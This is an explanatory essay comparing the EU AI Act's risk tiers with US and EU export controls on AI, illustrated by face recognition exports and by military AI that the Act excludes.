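# Risk-tier regulation and export controls for sensitive AI technology compared

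## How risk tiers and export controls work

Governments restrict sensitive artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through two kinds of law. Risk-tier regulation sorts AI systems or models by level of risk and sets stricter requirements for higher levels. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the leading example. Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain destinations or people, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

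Risk-tier regulation and export controls have different origins. The AI Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law, under which a manufacturer has to show that a lift or a toy meets set requirements before selling it. American export controls began with arms. According to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025), they spread to civilian goods in the 1940s, became near-embargoes during the Cold War, loosened over a long period after the late 1960s, and returned in the 2010s because of rivalry with China. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) contrasts a US rule aimed at particular countries with a European law aimed at categories of risk. That contrast is roughly right but incomplete, because a licence also depends on who the customer is and what the customer means to do. The same program may therefore need a licence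 for one buyer but not for another in the same country.

### The AI Act's tiers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) directly binds companies in every member state. It sorts AI systems into tiers, mostly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels.

The Act's top tier consists of nine banned practices. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, scraping the internet or CCTV for faces to build recognition databases and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ninth ban in July 2026. This ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of people who have not consented, and takes effect in December 2026.

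The wording of that ninth ban illustrates how the tiers work, because it restricts marketed products by their purpose or foreseeable results and leaves the underlying capability legal. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to make such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes it. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) leave providers free to develop the underlying ability to generate images.

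The next tier is high-risk systems, which the Act permits only if their provider and user meet set requirements. This tier includes software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides on credit, as well as safety parts of transport networks and surgical robots. The provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks before sale that it meets the requirements.

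An AI system can fall into this tier as a "safety component" of a product, a category that the July 2026 amendments narrowed. A system now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A feature that serves only convenience or better performance does not count, even in a product that EU safety law covers. Classification therefore depends a good deal on the purpose the provider states.

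The third level, limited risk, carries transparency duties. People should know when they are talking to a machine, and providers must mark artificial images and sound as artificial. All other systems, which the Commission says make up a large share of AI systems, carry almost no duties. Providers and deployers must still support AI literacy among their staff, but the amendments also softened this duty, which in the 2024 text was to ensure literacy.

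General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, so they fit badly into tiers that depend on use. The Act therefore regulates them separately from the systems that companies build on them. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists the annexes that set out two required sets of documentation, one with technical details about the model and one for the companies that build on it. A further annex gives criteria for identifying models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. One criterion is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

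### Who owes the duties

Most duties fall on the provider or the deployer. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. People who use AI privately have no duties under the Act. *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's reprint of the article that defines the Act's scope, also lists importers, distributors, and manufacturers who sell AI as part of their own products.

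Most providers take on duties when they place a product, system or model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. The duties are the same whether the provider is based in Paris, San Francisco or Hangzhou. A deployer in the EU, by contrast, has duties because it is located there.

Article 2 also applies the Act to firms outside the EU when their AI system's output is used in the Union. Suppose a Spanish bank hires a firm on another continent to score loan applicants, and the firm runs its AI at home and sends back only the scores. The Act covers the firm because the bank uses the scores in the Union, even though nobody has placed the system on the EU market. The rule's reach is a little unclear. The recital refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, which would exclude a firm whose output ended up there by accident, but the article itself omits the word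 "intended". The output rule also mentions only AI systems. For general-purpose models, the article's only trigger is being placed on the market.

The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. It also does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Systems released under free and open-source licences are exempt too, unless they are high-risk or come under the bans or the transparency duties.

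### An export licence, step by step

BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *A Tale of Two Systems* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2024) describes it as the first US statute to give the executive permanent authority over dual-use exports; earlier laws were temporary or relied on emergencies. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section requires the President to control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The President must also control Americans' activities anywhere in the world that support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military, security or intelligence services. Under the next section, the Commerce Secretary keeps a list of controlled items and a list of threatening foreign persons and uses, and issues licences. The Secretary can attach conditions to licences, suspend them or revoke them. BIS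 applies these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls weapons themselves under a separate statute, and the Treasury runs sanctions.

Exporters do most of the work of applying the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), usually before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns of a sale. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* has twenty-nine steps, most of which help answer a handful of questions. For example, an Ohio company with a program that finds cracks in metal from X-ray images would usually work through these questions itself before exporting the program.

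1. Do the EAR cover the program at all? They cover anything in the United States and anything of US origin wherever it has gone. They cover foreign-made goods if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of the value, 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few. They also cover some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or software, which is how BIS can reach a chip from an Asian factory.
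2. Is it on the list? The Commerce Control List consists of numbered technical descriptions. Each control-list entry has a code, called an ECCN in the United States, and the exporter looks for the one that fits. BIS will classify an item on request, but a company that classifies its own product wrongly still answers for the missing licence. Items with no entry go into a residual class, EAR99. Say the crack-finder lands there.
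3. Where is it going? An entry gives reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up those reasons on a chart of countries, and an X in the cell means that the sale needs a licence. EAR99 items skip the chart, so nothing yet stops a sale to a shipyard in Norway. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria have rules of their own.
4. Who will receive it? BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that it has reasonable cause to think act, or may act, against US security or foreign policy, and a sale to one of them can need a licence even for an EAR99 item. It also issues denial orders, which bar dealings with a person and which it very seldom lifts for a particular sale.
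5. What will they do with it? Some uses, above all in weapons of mass destruction, call for a licence whatever the item.

If an answer means that a licence is needed, the exporter can look for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for certain sales. Exceptions mostly cover licences that the list and the country chart require, and seldom those required because of the customer or the use. If no exception applies, the company applies for a licence or gives up the sale. BIS grants the licence, often with conditions, or refuses it. Other departments take part in the decision, and Congress has said that it should generally come within thirty days. The applicant pays no fee and is entitled to the reason for a refusal.

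The fifth question brings in the catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item because of who will use it or what they will use it for. *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, gives the missile rule as one example. If the Ohio company knows that a buyer will use the company's crack-finder to check the casings of a nuclear-capable missile, it needs a licence almost anywhere in the world, with an exception for French and British nuclear forces.

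Much therefore depends on what the exporter knows. Under BIS's guidance, a company may take its customer's word unless there are "red flags", in which case it must inquire. Examples include a buyer who declines installation that is included in the price, or an order for 120-volt equipment bound for a country that uses 220 volts. A company may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing what they want the product for, but none of these rules would catch a buyer who lies carefully.

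BIS can also supply the knowledge that triggers a licence requirement by sending a company an is-informed letter. The requirement applies to that company at once, without a public rule. The 2018 Act expressly provides for informing persons "individually by specific notice". BIS cites an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a forbidden use. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lets officials give the notice orally for certain foreign-made items, as long as a written notice follows within two working days.

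Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Showing the material on a screen or discussing it in conversation can count as a release. If an engineer from India on a work visa reads controlled source code in Seattle, her employer has exported it to India. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

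The EU has its own export controls under the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation. Bromley and Brockmann explain that the EU sets a common list of controlled items and each member state decides on licences.

### Sector rules, and where a rule can take hold

Sector rules apply to a single field, such as defence procurement. A ministry buying an AI system can write tests or limits on use into the contract, which the vendor must accept to make the sale. These rules matter in defence because the AI Act excludes military uses. Its recital on the exclusion describes public international law as the better framework for lethal force and leaves national security to the member states. Some civilian sectors also have their own rules. Article 2 leaves AI in aircraft and cars almost entirely to existing product law, and the July 2026 amendments let the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements for other products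 where the product law protects people equally well.

Any law a government uses to regulate AI has to apply at some point between the factory and the person the AI affects.

| Point | Under US export control | Under the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | A list entry can describe them by measurable performance | No duty on the sale of a chip |
| Model weights | Sending them abroad can need a licence; publishing them generally takes them outside the EAR | Duties begin when the provider places the model on the market |
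| Remote access | The general definition of "export" does not mention it | Duties can arise when a provider offers the system or model to users in the EU |
| Outputs | Matter mainly where the output is itself controlled technology | Use of a system's output in the Union can bind companies abroad |
| Uses | Catch-all controls on weapons and military uses | The main basis for the tiers |

Chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical and measurable. Cremean finds that BIS has focused most of its AI effort on them, notably through its limits on sales to China since 2022.

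Control lists are harder to apply to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explained in 2026 that most lists control software if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technology if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A basic learning algorithm almost always fails the second test because it serves too many purposes. A model trained on a weapons maker's own labelled data might well pass, but a general-purpose model that the same company bought off the shelf probably would not, even if it ended up in the same weapon.

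It also matters whether weights count as technology or as something closer to object code, since only technology and source code can give rise to a deemed export. BIS classified weights as technology when it wrote an entry for them in January 2025. The EAR still referred to that entry in August 2026, though that does not prove that BIS enforces it. The question hardly arises for an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, because the EAR exempt software and technology that are freely available to the public, with narrow exceptions for encryption and some firearm files.

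Remote access means using a chip or model over the internet without receiving the chip or the weights. The EAR define an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country, or a release of technology or source code. A person abroad who queries an American model receives only its answer. Related provisions, such as those on passwords that let a person obtain controlled software, also concern acquiring the item itself. Whether a state can treat the service itself as an export is one of the main legal problems in controlling frontier AI.

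### Five questions for each case

The same five questions bring out what either instrument, or a sector rule, can do in a particular case.

1. What triggers the rule? Under the AI Act it is usually a sale or a use. Under export control it is a transfer, and the transfer may be a gift, a download or a talk between colleagues. The 2018 Act applies "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction".
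2. Whom does it bind? The AI Act assigns duties by role. Export control can bind anyone who handles the item, down to the courier. Cremean recounts how the Commerce Department fined FedEx for carrying packages with restricted contents, though the company said that no screening system could catch them all. FedEx sued and lost, then lost again on appeal.
3. What object does it reach? The object may be a chip, a set of weights, a finished system or a single use, and a rule written for one can miss the others completely.
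4. When does it apply? The AI Act generally leaves a model alone while it is still in development. Export control can apply on the day the first foreign researcher sees the code, but it largely lets go once the developer publishes.
5. What must the state show, and what can it order? Under the AI Act an authority has to tie its case to a tier or a listed duty, and it can then order a provider to correct a product or withdraw it, and can impose fines. The US export statute tells the government to use controls only after full consideration of the economic effects, and only as far as necessary. For emerging technologies the government must also weigh what foreign countries are developing, the harm to American development, and whether the control would work. In court these limits have counted for little so far. Judges ask whether a control has a rational link to a legitimate interest, and by Cremean's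 count in 2025 the FedEx suit was the only challenge to the 2018 Act's application. With an is-informed letter the state shows its reasons to one company, if it shows them at all, which is why this question weighs most in the case of the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline.

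## Face recognition sold inside and outside the EU

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into measurements and compares them with others on file. The same program can unlock a phone, find a burglar in last week's footage or pick one person out of a crowd as she walks past a camera. The AI Act places these uses in different tiers. Suppose a company in Lyon makes this kind of program and sells it first to police in the EU, then to a police force on another continent.

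### The uses that Article 5 bans

Four of the bans in Article 5, which the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu reprints, matter to the Lyon company. Three of them cover selling as well as using:

- AI that builds or expands a face database by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV.
- AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
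- AI that uses biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face) to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Police may still categorise biometric data in some ways, and anyone may label or filter a dataset that they acquired lawfully.

Whether a seller breaks these bans depends heavily on purpose. A general face-analysis program is not unlawful merely because an employer could use it to read staff moods. An employer who does so breaks the ban, even if the sales contract ruled out that use, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

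The fourth ban covers police use of "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places, which means matching the faces of passers-by live. In this case Article 5 bans only the use, so the Lyon company may sell a live system to the French police, who break the law only if they run it outside the exceptions.

Police may use live face recognition to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

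Even then, the police can use it only if their country has passed a law allowing it. A country may pass a stricter law than the Act or none at all. Before starting, the force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency it can register later. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an urgent case the police can begin first and ask for approval within 24 hours, but if refused they must stop at once and delete everything, including the matches. They must also notify two regulators of each use, and they may not base a decision that harms someone legally on a match alone. Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs that let them decline this ban.

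The fourth ban covers only police work, so it does not apply to a shopping centre that matches its visitors' faces live for its own purposes. EU data-protection law restricts what the centre may do with the faces, and the AI Act places the system in the high-risk tier.

### The high-risk uses, and the work they bring

*Annex III*, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the Act's high-risk uses. Its first heading, biometrics, covers remote identification, emotion recognition, and sorting people by sensitive traits, but only where other law permits these uses. It excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. A later heading adds systems that recognise or identify people in migration and border control, except for checks on travel documents.

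Whether a face recognition system is high-risk depends largely on whether it is "remote", as examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance show. If cameras on a stadium's walls record a fight and the club later compares the faces with a database, the system is high-risk. A turnstile camera that checks each visitor against a list of banned fans is not, because visitors step in front of it to get in. The Commission treats this as taking part in the identification, which seems generous to the stadium, since visitors who want to see the match have little choice. Following a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by the colour of his jacket is not high-risk either, because it does not involve measuring his body.

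| What a customer does with the software | Treatment under the AI Act | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builds a face database by untargeted scraping | Banned, as is selling AI for that purpose | 2 February 2025 |
| Infers employees' emotions | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Matches passers-by live for the police | Use banned, with exceptions; sale lawful | 2 February 2025 |
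| Searches stored footage for a suspect | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Reads the mood of a concert crowd from faces and voices | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Checks faces at a turnstile or unlocks a phone | Not high-risk as biometrics | – |

The provider of a high-risk system does most of its compliance work before the first sale. To manage risk, the Lyon company has to identify what could go wrong, such as a false match that leads to an arrest, and make it less likely. Besides the documentation and logs, it needs training and test data of adequate quality and must give the police instructions for use. The program has to be suitably accurate and resistant to attack.

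One of these duties may require the company to use data that data-protection law restricts. To check whether its program misidentifies members of one ethnic group more often than others, the company may need test pictures labelled by ethnicity. The 2024 Act included an exception for this. The July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the exception into a new article and extended it to users of high-risk systems and to other AI. The company may use the labels only if synthetic or anonymised data will not do, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

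Human oversight is stricter for remote identification than for other high-risk systems. Article 14 of the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the user acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can lift that requirement for police and border forces if they consider it disproportionate, so officers may act without a second person's confirmation in cases where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty.

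The next step is the conformity assessment, which providers carry out themselves for most of Annex III. Biometrics is the only Annex III field where an outside body may have to do the assessment, and a recital of the 2026 amendments confirms that this is still so. If the system passes, the provider declares that it conforms, puts the CE mark on it and registers it. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

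The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the police force, which is the deployer. The force must follow the system's instructions, put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight, and keep the logs for at least six months. Any input data it controls must be relevant and representative enough for the purpose. If the force finds that the system is unregistered, it may not use it. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator.

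Searches of stored footage have separate rules. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or another authority whose decision a court can review. They need no approval for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts tied to the crime. That exception is wide, because identifying an unknown face on a recording is the most obvious police use of the software. Untargeted searches, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, are banned. Police must record each use in the police file and report on their use every year.

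### The dates after the 2026 amendment

No system is legally high-risk yet. The article that classifies systems, along with the duties of providers and deployers, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as lifts. The Lyon company sells its program by itself, so the earlier date applies to it. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late.

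The transitional rules lengthen the delay further. A high-risk system that is on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The cutoff applies to the type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. For systems meant for public authorities, including the police, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. For a private customer such as the shopping centre it has no end date, so a company with a finished product has a reason to sell it early and then keep the design unchanged. But software usually changes often, and a seller that wants to keep improving its matching may find it hard to avoid a significant design change.

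The rules that bind today are mainly those in Article 5. Its original bans began in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted early in 2026 that no authority had announced any action under them. Softened staff training duties also apply. The transparency duties and the Act's wider enforcement framework took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The transparency duties require organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for lawful crime detection.

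Police currently face stricter rules for matching faces live than for matching them in recordings. A force that wants to match faces live in a square needs a national law, an impact assessment and an approval. If it records the square and runs the same program on the recording the next day, the AI Act's 48-hour rule does not yet apply, and it may not apply before 2030 to a system the force already owns. Until the rule applies, the limits come from data-protection law for police and any rules the country has added.

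### Selling the banned system abroad

Now the company sells the program to a police force outside the EU, which intends to run it live on every street camera in the capital with no court involved. That would be illegal in France. Does the AI Act prevent the sale?

The foreign sale meets none of the conditions that bring a company under the Act, even in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page. The company first supplies the program on another market, and both the police who use it and the people it identifies are outside the EU. Article 5 has no export clause, and its bans on "placing on the market" apply only to the Union market.

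So the Act does not stop the company from exporting live identification, which it could lawfully sell in the EU, or the products that it could not. For example, it is unlawful to market a tool built to scrape faces from the internet in Lyon, but the AI Act does not prohibit shipping that tool from Lyon to a buyer overseas. A version made only for export is also exempt from the high-risk duties, so it needs no risk management file, logs or conformity assessment.

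The Act could still apply in some cases. If the company itself scrapes the faces in France and exports the finished database, it is using a banned system inside the Union, so the ban on use should apply. If the foreign force passes its matches to police in the EU, the output is used in the Union. Article 2 exempts foreign authorities that work with the EU under a police or judicial agreement, provided that they adequately protect fundamental rights, but the European force is still responsible for its own use of the matches. A hosted service is harder to classify. Under the Commission's guidelines, the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even when contractors operate it. On that reading, the foreign police remain the deployer, and outside the Act, even when the matching runs on a server in Lyon.

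### What the Dual-Use Regulation can stop

The EU law that could block the sale is the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. Its common list, Annex I, includes some surveillance technology. Article 5 of the Regulation, which is unrelated to Article 5 of the AI Act, contains a catch-all control for items not on the list. Freshfields' *EU guidelines on the export of cyber surveillance items* explains that this control is specific to cyber-surveillance.

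The Commission's guidance treats face recognition as a possible unlisted item, so the Lyon company has to check whether the catch-all applies.

1. Is the program a cyber-surveillance item? The Regulation defines these as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people, by monitoring or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The recitals, in the summary by the law firm Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, leave out items for purely commercial uses.
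2. What will the buyer do with it? The control concerns internal repression and serious violations of human rights or of the law of war.
3. Who knows? If the national licensing authority tells the company that the program is or may be meant for such use, the company needs a licence. If the company learns of the intended use through its own checks, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require one.

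If the company's checks turn up nothing and the authority has not written to it, the sale can go ahead without a licence. The American controls on use work similarly, and both are weak against a customer who lies or tells only part of the truth. For example, a police force can truthfully reply that it wants to find missing children without mentioning its other intended uses.

The Commission published guidance on these controls in October 2024. According to SIPRI, its main purpose is to help exporters judge when to alert the authority. Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls* notes that the guidance does not bind exporters. As quoted in the trade journal WorldECR (2024), the guidance accepts that face recognition has many legitimate uses, but says that face and emotion recognition for monitoring or analysing stored video "could fall within the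 scope of the definition of cyber-surveillance item". Mondaq's *EU's new export due diligence guidelines* also lists face recognition among the mainly commercial products that a buyer could repurpose and that exporters should treat with particular care.

The word "could" leaves the company room to argue that its product falls outside the definition. It can say that it designed a general matching program, which airports and banks also buy, and did not specially design anything for covert surveillance. It can also say that cameras on poles are in plain view. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a person who sees the camera cannot tell that a program is identifying her. The first is a real obstacle to applying the definition. A version with a police watchlist, links to a city's cameras and alerts to patrols would be easier to bring within the definition than the matching engine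 sold alone, even though the engine does the identifying.

The quoted passage also fits poorly with the AI Act. It emphasizes stored video, whereas the AI Act is strictest about live matching. The passage does not exclude live systems, however, and most of them also store images.

Investigations described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act at risk as European Parliament may legitimize abusive technologies* found that companies based in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance systems, including face recognition and network cameras, to important players in China's mass surveillance. Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* links products from the same three countries to programmes that target Uyghurs. Amnesty also identified cameras made by the Dutch company TKH Security in public places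 and on police infrastructure in occupied East Jerusalem.

These cases are poor tests of the 2021 Regulation. Amnesty was already reporting on the sales to China in 2020, before the catch-all existed, so those sales show what the older rules allowed. The East Jerusalem case concerns cameras, and an ordinary camera would probably fall outside a definition that requires special design for covert surveillance, even if someone else's software later uses its pictures to identify people.

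### The argument over an export ban

While the AI Act was still under negotiation, Amnesty International and other groups in a coalition led by European Digital Rights (EDRi) pressed for a ban on exporting systems that the EU would not allow at home. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty called the lawmakers' reluctance a "flagrant double-standard". He argued that the EU was presenting itself as a leader in trustworthy AI while leaving its companies free to sell elsewhere what it judged too dangerous for its own residents. After negotiators reached a deal without the ban, Amnesty repeated the charge and gave social scoring as an example. EDRi later complained, in a statement on migration, that the Act did not address how AI made in the EU affects people outside it.

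If scraping the internet for faces violates the rights of people in the EU, it also violates the rights of people elsewhere, and for some products this moral argument against exports is hard to answer. The AI Act does not restrict these exports because it rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection, while exports belong to trade policy. That is no reason to leave the gap open, because the EU could close it with a trade law, as it has for other goods. Regulation 2019/125, for example, bans the export of equipment that has no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows and electric chairs.

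Unlike a gallows, face recognition has lawful uses, which makes the case for an export ban harder to make. The AI Act bans scraping tools themselves, but for live identification systems it bans a use, with exceptions, and does not ban their sale. An export rule that copied the Act exactly, as the slogan of banning exports of "banned systems" suggests, would therefore miss live identification systems, the product that campaigners mention most. A broader rule would stop a company from selling Canadian police a system that French police can buy, whatever supervision Canadian courts provide.

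Amnesty responds that the exceptions are themselves a mistake. Citing its research in New York, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories, it argues that no safeguards can prevent the harm and that the EU should ban face recognition for mass surveillance at home as well. This position is consistent, but it makes the export ban on live systems depend on first winning the domestic argument, which Amnesty lost in 2023.

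Opponents of export limits usually also argue that buyers will go elsewhere. Amnesty's cases do not settle this, because they show that Chinese buyers chose European products but not whether they had alternatives. Even if buyers could switch suppliers, the complaint about double standards would remain, because it concerns what European companies profit from.

Defenders of the existing system can also point to the catch-all, which lets an authority block a sale to a police force that plans to track dissidents and allow a sale to one that does not. This suits a product with good and bad uses better than a flat ban, provided that the authority hears about the sale, which at present it may not. Adding remote face identification to Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation would solve this problem, because exporters need a licence for a listed item whatever they know about the customer. The entry would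 have to cover a city's watchlist system but not the software that unlocks a phone. Drafters could reasonably start with the AI Act's test of whether a system identifies people from a distance without their taking part, although a matching engine sold as a component could still fall outside it.

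## Military AI and the rules of defence buyers

The AI Act's limits on live face recognition apply to the French police but not to the French army at war, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. None of its duties or bans apply to these systems, and the Act sets no lighter tier for armies. The exclusion also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the Union only for those purposes.

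The purpose decides the matter, whoever the user is. Recital 24 explains what happens when a system has several purposes or changes from one to another:

- A company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes has to make it comply with the Act. An army that buys it can still use it for military work outside the Act.
- If an organisation takes a military system and uses it for policing, disaster relief or other civilian work, even for a short time, the system comes under the Act. That organisation then has to ensure that it complies.
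- If an army adopts a civilian product, the army's use is outside the Act, but the provider keeps its duties for the civilian sales.

The exclusion mentions only AI systems, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models still apply to a model on the open market when an army also buys it.

### One program and three customers

An Estonian firm might make a program that finds people and vehicles in drone video. The army might want it to locate enemy positions, the foreign intelligence service to watch another state's bases, and the border force to spot people crossing a forest at night.

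While the firm sells only to the army and the intelligence service, it has no obligations under the Act. It need not keep a risk file or check how often the program mistakes a farmer for a soldier. If it also sells the program to the border force, the program must meet the high-risk requirements once they apply, because Annex III lists systems that detect people in border control.

The army might instead lend its own copy to the border force for a summer. In that case, the firm has sold nothing for civilian use, and the border force has to ensure that the program complies, which is hard for an agency that did not build the program and may never have seen its training data.

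In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects firms with both military and civilian customers to need two versions of a product, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The second version seems optional, since Recital 24 lets an army use a compliant product. Vogiatzoglou herself doubts that a separate version made to avoid the Act would be profitable.

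Intelligence services are the hardest customers to classify, because the Act covers public security but not national security, and EU law defines the two in similar words. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on the retention of telecoms data, the EU's Court of Justice described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. As Verfassungsblog explains, the Court distinguishes the two by the type of threat involved. A threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while public security deals with the general and permanent risk of serious crime and disorder.

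A firm cannot apply that test when it sells a program, because the result depends on later events. French soldiers have patrolled streets and railway stations against terrorism since 2015. If they ran the program on station cameras, lawyers could argue for either label, and the label would decide whether the Act applied.

### Whether EU case law narrows the exclusion

Vogiatzoglou also argues that Article 2(3) is wider than EU law allows. The Court has long read security exceptions narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net* it held that the national-security exception covers only what state bodies do on their own. If a government requires private companies to take part in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies and the Court can review the measure. Article 2(3) drops that distinction because it applies regardless of what type of entity does the work. Vogiatzoglou treats the Court's case law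 as part of the EU's primary law, which overrides an ordinary regulation. On that view, the Estonian firm might owe duties even for a program it sells only to the intelligence service.

The 2020 case gives this argument only weak support. The Court was deciding whether states could invoke national security to escape a directive that already regulated telecoms companies. It did not hold that EU legislators must cover private companies that supply intelligence services in every new law. The argument is weaker still for armies, because Recital 24 also justifies the military exclusion by the special character of defence policy.

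The argument from the Court's narrow reading of national-security exclusions is much stronger for data protection, because the EU's data-protection laws contain such exclusions themselves. If an intelligence service feeds an AI program pictures or location data that a private company first collected, Verfassungsblog concludes that data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. So a person harmed by a military system may have a legal claim, even though the AI Act did not require anyone to test the system.

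### How export law classifies the same software

To sell to an army outside the EU, the Estonian firm has to find out whether its program is on a control list. The lists have few entries for AI as such. SIPRI's 2026 analysis, by Kolja Brockmann, uses the definitions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. On the dual-use list, each controlled item has subcategories for related software and technology. The munitions list has one entry for software and another for technology.

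An export control list can describe software by its technical features. Other software needs a licence only if it meets the "specially designed or modified" test, for instance by giving a controlled item a particular function or raising it to a listed level of performance. States differ in how strictly they apply this test.

Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and models, or technical assistance. It needs a licence only if it is "required", meaning that the product depends on it for its controlled performance or functions. Basic scientific research, anything in the public domain and software on open retail sale are generally exempt.

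An AI product has parts that could fall into either category. Say that a missile maker abroad orders a version of the drone program that steers a missile onto tanks. The tests would probably come out like this:

| Part of the product | Likely category | Does it meet the test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The basic learning algorithm | Software or technology | Almost never; it serves too many purposes and is usually open source |
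| Raw drone video | Technology, if anything | Rarely; raw data does not enable much by itself |
| Pictures of tanks, labelled for this missile | Technology | Quite possibly "required" |
| The model trained on those pictures | Software or technology | Probably "specially designed" for the missile |
| A general image model bought off the shelf | Software or technology | Usually not, even inside the missile |

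Brockmann suggests looking for signs of intention at each stage of development. The developer sets a goal, gathers and labels data, chooses a learning method and trains the model, and every choice narrows what the model is good for. Many arms makers label their own data or commission a private data set, which makes it easier for a licensing authority to establish what the model is for.

When the same inquiry is applied to a general-purpose model, neither the goal nor the data points to a controlled item, because the developer wanted breadth. Brockmann accepts this result because licensing every widely useful model would seriously disrupt research and trade. He is probably right about the disruption, but the tests depend on the developer's intent, and an army may want a general-purpose model precisely because it wasn't built for a particular use. If a customer trains the model further on targeting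 data, that copy may be controlled under the words "or modified", while the original stays off the list.

Catch-all controls cover only some transfers of unlisted AI models. Under the international standards that SIPRI describes, an unlisted model needs a licence if it is going to be used in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or if it is going to a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Some states, including the United States, have broader controls. Enforcement also depends on an authority learning of the transfer, which happens over a network and gives customs no shipment to inspect. Finding a violation can require an audit with digital forensics, and some researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

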